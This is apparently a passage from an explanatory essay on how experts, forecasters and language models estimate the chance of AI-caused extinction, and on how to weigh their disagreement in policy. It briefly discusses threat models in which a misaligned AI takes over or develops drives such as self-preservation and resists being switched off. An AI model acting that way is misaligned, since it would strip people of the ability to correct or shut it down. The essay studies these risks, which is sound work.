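The Institute found signs that such numbers are very unstable when it surveyed several hundred members of the public. At first their median answer was a 2% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, which is between the experts' figure and the superforecasters'. After the researchers showed the same people the odds of some rare events, the median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller. In a later version the researchers removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest odds still on the list. Perhaps they had meant "very unlikely" all along and didn't much care which number expressed it. Karger hadn't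 tried this on superforecasters or experts. They are more used to probabilities and many had thought about AI before, so their answers would probably change less, but nobody knows how much less.

Example probabilities can improve people's estimates as well as distort them. During the podcast, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He told her the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning, and changed her answer to one in 70,000. The correct figure is about one in 50,000.

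Karger hopes to use questions like this to learn which ways of asking produce accurate small probabilities, and then to move gradually to harder cases. Forecasters could start with deaths from lightning this year and go on to deaths from lightning in 50 years, when technology may have changed the risk in unforeseeable ways. That would be a better test of whether people can estimate remote dangers than any of the 38 questions. But even for the 50-year forecast, they could start from a count of past lightning deaths, while forecasters estimating the chance of extinction from AI have no such count.

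## What to believe when the experts disagree

People who want a probability of AI catastrophe usually ask the experts, because there are no past cases to count. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

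### The newest survey and its wording

AI Impacts published its next round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, though the researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, says that the median answer to the same question doubled to 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. When Grace's team combined three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%. If just a few of them had given slightly lower answers, the median would have been below 10%, and because people tend to give round numbers, it might have dropped back to 5%.

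The team had emailed 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied. In 2023 it checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but within each group, worried researchers may still have been more likely to reply than calm ones. The team also thinks the new survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where the team found researchers to contact.

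Answers about dates depend heavily on the wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but their date for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 2098. In 2023 the two dates were 2047 and 2116. Since an occupation is made of tasks, it is hard to see why the second milestone should come decades after the first. In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the contrast "makes no sense", and Grace's team isn't sure what causes it.

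Answers to the extinction question look steadier. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the team asked about outcomes like extinction in four ways in 2023, and that three of the medians were 5% and the other was 10%. But one version covered only the next 100 years, while the general one had no time limit. Researchers may have answered both similarly because they expect nearly all the danger to fall within a century, as Mowshowitz does. Or they may have picked 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about", whatever period the question named. If so, their answers would be consistent without being well thought out.

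Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer but small survey, in which the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. About 30% of them found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not plausible at all. These answers can't be compared with those from AI Impacts, because "very plausible" could mean a probability of 10% or 60%.

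### Why researchers differ

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated and humans could always switch off an AI that misbehaved. People in the other cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Safety researchers averaged 1.3 on the statement about switching AIs off, and academics averaged 2.9.

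Field also found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts knew the least about such concepts, and Field concludes that explaining the concepts clearly would help. It might, but their lack of worry could also explain why they knew less, because people who find the worry silly are unlikely to read much about it.

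The sample included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from one Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to, so conclusions about them are limited. The two clusters also overlap. About 43% of the experts agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

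Safety researchers disagree with each other more than their publications suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024 by the research organisation FAR AI, draws on interviews with 17 of them to record opinions that "exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". Seven more or less accepted the usual story, in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others were more concerned about extreme inequality or a collapse of human institutions. They also disagreed about how fast the transition to superhuman AI would be. David Krueger thought it quite plausible that the world could go from nearly normal to superhuman systems running amok in less than a month, whereas Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years.

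Many of the 17 interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to answer. The interviewer also noticed that people often understood the questions slightly differently, which a questionnaire would probably have hidden.

### Who counts as an expert

When nobody has had feedback on the outcome, no group can show its expertise through results, and the answer depends largely on whom you ask. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University that answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. Their median answer was around 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. Some of that difference comes from changes to the question and two years of AI progress, but people who spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction are probably not typical either.

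Machine learning researchers are the people most likely to know how training works. But most of the experts in Field's survey were academics in or near machine learning, and many of them barely knew the arguments they were judging. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since they are more likely to have joined it.

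Safety researchers know the arguments, but many chose their job because they found those arguments convincing. Some also work for the companies they are warning about. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary. It is hard to know which way to correct for that, since employees might exaggerate the danger to make their product sound powerful, or play it down to keep working on it with a clear conscience. Palisade found most of its speakers through its own contacts and says they aren't representative.

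Superforecasters have a proven record on other kinds of questions, but they underestimated AI progress. Historians of technology also have a claim to be believed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the lessons of past technologies, but none of those technologies could make plans.

A reader can consult different experts on different parts of the question. With an argument like Carlsmith's, it makes sense to ask machine learning researchers whether the systems will be feasible, and people who study disasters and governments whether a trillion dollars of damage would bring a response in time. The experts might struggle to assume earlier premises they find ridiculous, and it's still unclear whom to ask about the premise that alignment will be hard. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is as good a candidate as anyone. In *We Won't Know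 the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that everyone will die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, but he has had no feedback on that premise either.

### Meeting someone who disagrees

Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In separate 2007 papers, David Christensen and Adam Elga defended what is now called the equal-weight view. Under this view, someone who learns that a peer disagrees should give the peer's opinion as much weight as their own.

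In Christensen's example, two friends at a restaurant agree to add a tip and split the total equally, and each works out the shares in their head. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and neither is usually more accurate. It seems obvious that both should now be much less sure of their answers. The first friend can't say, "I've done the sum and it's $43, so you must have made a mistake", because that sum is what they disagree about. Christensen's principle is that people should judge how reliable an opponent is without relying on the reasoning that led to the disagreement.

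Elga adds a reason not to stand firm. Suppose one of the friends trusts their own answer whenever the two disagree. After 50 disagreements, that friend will believe they were right far more often than the other, and will conclude that they are better at arithmetic. It would be absurd to conclude this when nobody has ever checked a bill.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view ignores the original evidence. Suppose that evidence supports a 1% risk. One person reads it correctly and says 1%, while a peer blunders and says 30%. Under the equal-weight view, both should adopt the same estimate, so the blunder counts as much as the good reasoning. If both had blundered and said 30% and 50%, they should settle on something in between, even though the evidence still supports 1%. Kelly thinks a peer's disagreement is additional evidence, to be weighed together with the original evidence.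 So the person who reasoned well should move toward the peer's estimate, but may not have to move halfway.

Kelly may be right that the better reasoner is entitled to adjust their opinion less, but the person who blundered feels just as sure of having reasoned well, so neither can use this to find out which one they are. The equal-weight view avoids this problem only if people can tell who their peers are, which is hard when they disagree about nearly everything connected with the question.

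Elga discussed this problem using the example of abortion. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related moral and factual questions. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of them, so neither regards the other as a peer, and the equal-weight view doesn't tell them to compromise. Field's clusters suggest that AI risk is similar. An alarmed person who meets a sceptic will find that they also disagree about off switches, goals and self-preservation, and may conclude that the sceptic isn't good at this subject.

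That conclusion is unfair by Christensen's principle, because the alarmed person reaches it using views that the sceptic disputes. But if the alarmed person sets aside everything in dispute, they may have little left to judge the sceptic by except qualifications and manner. They then have no good reason either to accept or to reject the sceptic as a peer.

Christensen does allow people to dismiss some answers. If one friend says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can ignore it, because they both know that a share can't exceed the total. People in the AI debate sometimes dismiss each other's estimates in the same way. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, about 50% from Hinton and Christiano, and almost 100% from Yudkowsky. Nothing that both sides accept rules out a very high or very low estimate. A literal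 0% is the exception, because multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero, so no evidence could change the estimate of someone who really meant it. LeCun presumably means that the risk is too small to worry about.

### Splitting the difference between 20% and 0.1%

Anyone who does decide to give two people equal weight also has to decide what "halfway" means. Suppose an alarmed person puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is

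(20% + 0.1%) / 2 = 10.05%

The other common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying them and taking the square root. Odds for 20% are 1 to 4, or 0.25, and odds for 0.1% are 1 to 999, or about 0.001. So

√(0.25 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0158

which is a probability of about 1.6%. Both methods treat the two people equally, yet the first answer is more than six times the second. The choice matters even more when one of them holds an extreme view:

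| The two credences | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.1% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 20% and 0.0001% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 90% and 0.1% | 45% | 8.7% |
| 20% and exactly 0% | 10% | 0% |

If the sceptic's estimate changes from one in a thousand to one in a million, the geometric mean falls by a factor of about 30, while the arithmetic mean barely changes. A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates are. This sensitivity is a serious weakness because people's very small probabilities are so unstable.

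The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks one of the two people understands AI and the other doesn't, but has no idea which. They should give the 20% and the 0.1% each a 50% chance of being the right figure, which gives a total of 10.05%. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks both people are estimating the same quantity and that their mistakes multiply or divide the odds. If one person's odds are ten times too high and the other's are ten times too low, the mistakes cancel out.

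The two methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose the auditors in the earlier example find signs of trouble, with a likelihood ratio of 3. The alarmed person's credence rises from 20% to 42.9% and the sceptic's from 0.1% to 0.3%, giving an arithmetic mean of 21.6%. But averaging the original figures first, to 10.05%, and then applying the same evidence gives 25.1%. The geometric mean gives the same answer in either order, which is one reason some forecasters prefer it.

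The arithmetic mean can be repaired by changing the weights, because the finding is also evidence about which of the two people to trust. The signs had a 30% chance of appearing if the alarmed theory was true and 10% if it was false, so the alarmed person gave them a 14% chance of appearing and the sceptic 10.02%. The alarmed person should now get 58% of the weight. With that change, averaging after the update gives 25.1%, the same as averaging before it. So neither method is a mistake, but they address different questions about why the two people disagree, and the disagreement doesn't show which question is the right one.

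Both methods are sometimes wrong. Suppose two people start at 5%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the risk is real. Both move to about 17%, so any average of their estimates is also about 17%. But someone who has both pieces of evidence should multiply the original odds by 16 and arrive at about 46%. If the two people had found the same piece of evidence, 17% would be correct.

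### Ten experts who read the same books

What ten experts' agreement is worth therefore depends on where they got their opinions. There is a simple formula for this if the experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Averaging n of them is only as good as averaging this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ten experts learned from the same texts and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, they count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. Adding more hardly helps, since even a million would count as only about two. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 1,580 researchers in the AI Impacts survey would count as about ten. Nobody knows the real correlation, which could only be measured by comparing the researchers' estimates with the truth.

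Some of the experts' shared influences are easy to see. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who surveyed safety researchers for *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, warned that some of them had been following a forum discussion of the subject, which could have influenced their numbers. They may also have known that he considered the risk high. FAR AI's interviewer tried to avoid this by asking people to give their own views without deferring to anyone, but some interviewees still complained that their field was insular and had too little independent thought.

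A whole field can also change its mind together, and surveying more experts won't reveal a mistake they all share. Daniel Filan, one of the 17, recalled that when AlphaGo was the most exciting system, many people thought the first general AI would look like AlphaGo. Now they expect it to look like a language model, and he wondered whether they were making the same mistake again.

Language models are an extreme case. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 of them, and the median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%, and the human researchers' answers varied five times as much. But the models learned from much of the same writing, which probably includes the surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, researchers or other experts. Kauk says that their answers "are not independent judgments". A chatbot's estimate that matches the median researcher's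 therefore adds little evidence, because it probably reflects the same survey.

Sceptics have shared sources too. Superforecasters learn similar habits, such as starting from how often something has happened before, and practise on similar questions. If that starting point fails for a technology without precedent, it will fail for nearly all of them at once. But shared sources can also be a reason for trust. Physicists learn from much the same textbooks, and we trust them more for it because other people have tested the contents thousands of times.

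### Whether governments should use these numbers

In a July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should leave these probabilities out of their decisions. They looked at three ways of arriving at a probability. An insurer can count past car crashes, but there are no past AI catastrophes and no similar enough events to count instead. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from a tested theory, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, and they think that putting a number on a feeling makes it look more rigorous than it is. Forecasters' good records don't help much, because it would take an enormous number of questions to show that someone is good at judging very rare events.

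They also argued that for a restriction to be legitimate, a government must give people reasons they could accept, and that a contested guess isn't such a reason. People who worry about AI agree with part of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a long survey of ways AI could cause harm, acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of doom.

One reply is that governments can't avoid the question by refusing to answer it. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and a government values the lives of eight billion people at $1 million each, which is low by the usual standards. The loss would then be $8 quadrillion, and the measure is worth its cost if

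probability of extinction × 0.1 × $8 quadrillion > cost

If the measure costs $10 billion, the probability has to be above about one in 80,000 for it to be worth its cost. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not anyone has said so. Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that keeping control of AI "does not require drastic policy interventions" sounds like a judgement about how large the risk is.

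Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that governments don't have to make decisions by this formula. A court doesn't convict someone because the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, and a parliament can reasonably refuse to ban something without evidence. Another problem is that when the possible loss is $8 quadrillion, the formula justifies spending a lot of money on even a one-in-a-million risk, so anyone who can describe a new way for humanity to die could use it to demand public funding. The assumption that the measure would remove a tenth of the risk is also a guess.

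Another reply is that some measures are worth taking at any credence in the range. The $10 billion measure is a bargain at both 20% and 0.1%, so the alarmed person and the sceptic can both support it without settling their argument. But a long halt to AI development that costs $40 trillion and also removes a tenth of the risk is worth it only if the risk is above 5%, so the alarmed person should favour it and the sceptic should oppose it. A government that averages their probabilities will halt AI development if it uses the arithmetic mean and let it continue if it uses the geometric mean. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers a similar question, how much a planner should pay to remove the risk entirely, but its probabilities are admittedly rough guesses and it does not use them to make predictions.

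AI researchers' own preferences roughly follow this pattern. In the newest AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. But 34% would feel most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it kept its current speed. So the researchers, whose median risk estimate is 10%, mostly agree on the smaller step of doing more safety research but disagree about how fast AI should develop.

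Experts' probability estimates are already part of the policy debate. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Neil Thompson, Peter Slattery and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk each a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes extra precautions. In GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Thompson calls the findings a "call to arms" and says that nobody would tolerate risks at that level in aviation or nuclear power.

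Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to that comparison, because engineers in those industries can base their figures on a long record of failures. The study's definition of "catastrophe" also includes a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far from extinction. The researchers warn against combining the 18 figures. Treating them as independent 10% risks would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but the categories overlap, so a single disaster could count under several of them.

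It can also be hard to tell which measures are safe to take however likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who fears that a careless developer will lose control of powerful AI might see a rule that only a few licensed companies may build it as a precaution with little downside. Narayanan and Kapoor think that concentrating AI in a few hands would leave society more fragile, with fewer people able to find faults and build defences. If they are right, the rule could increase the danger, and it would then be a mistake whether one puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% or 0.1%.
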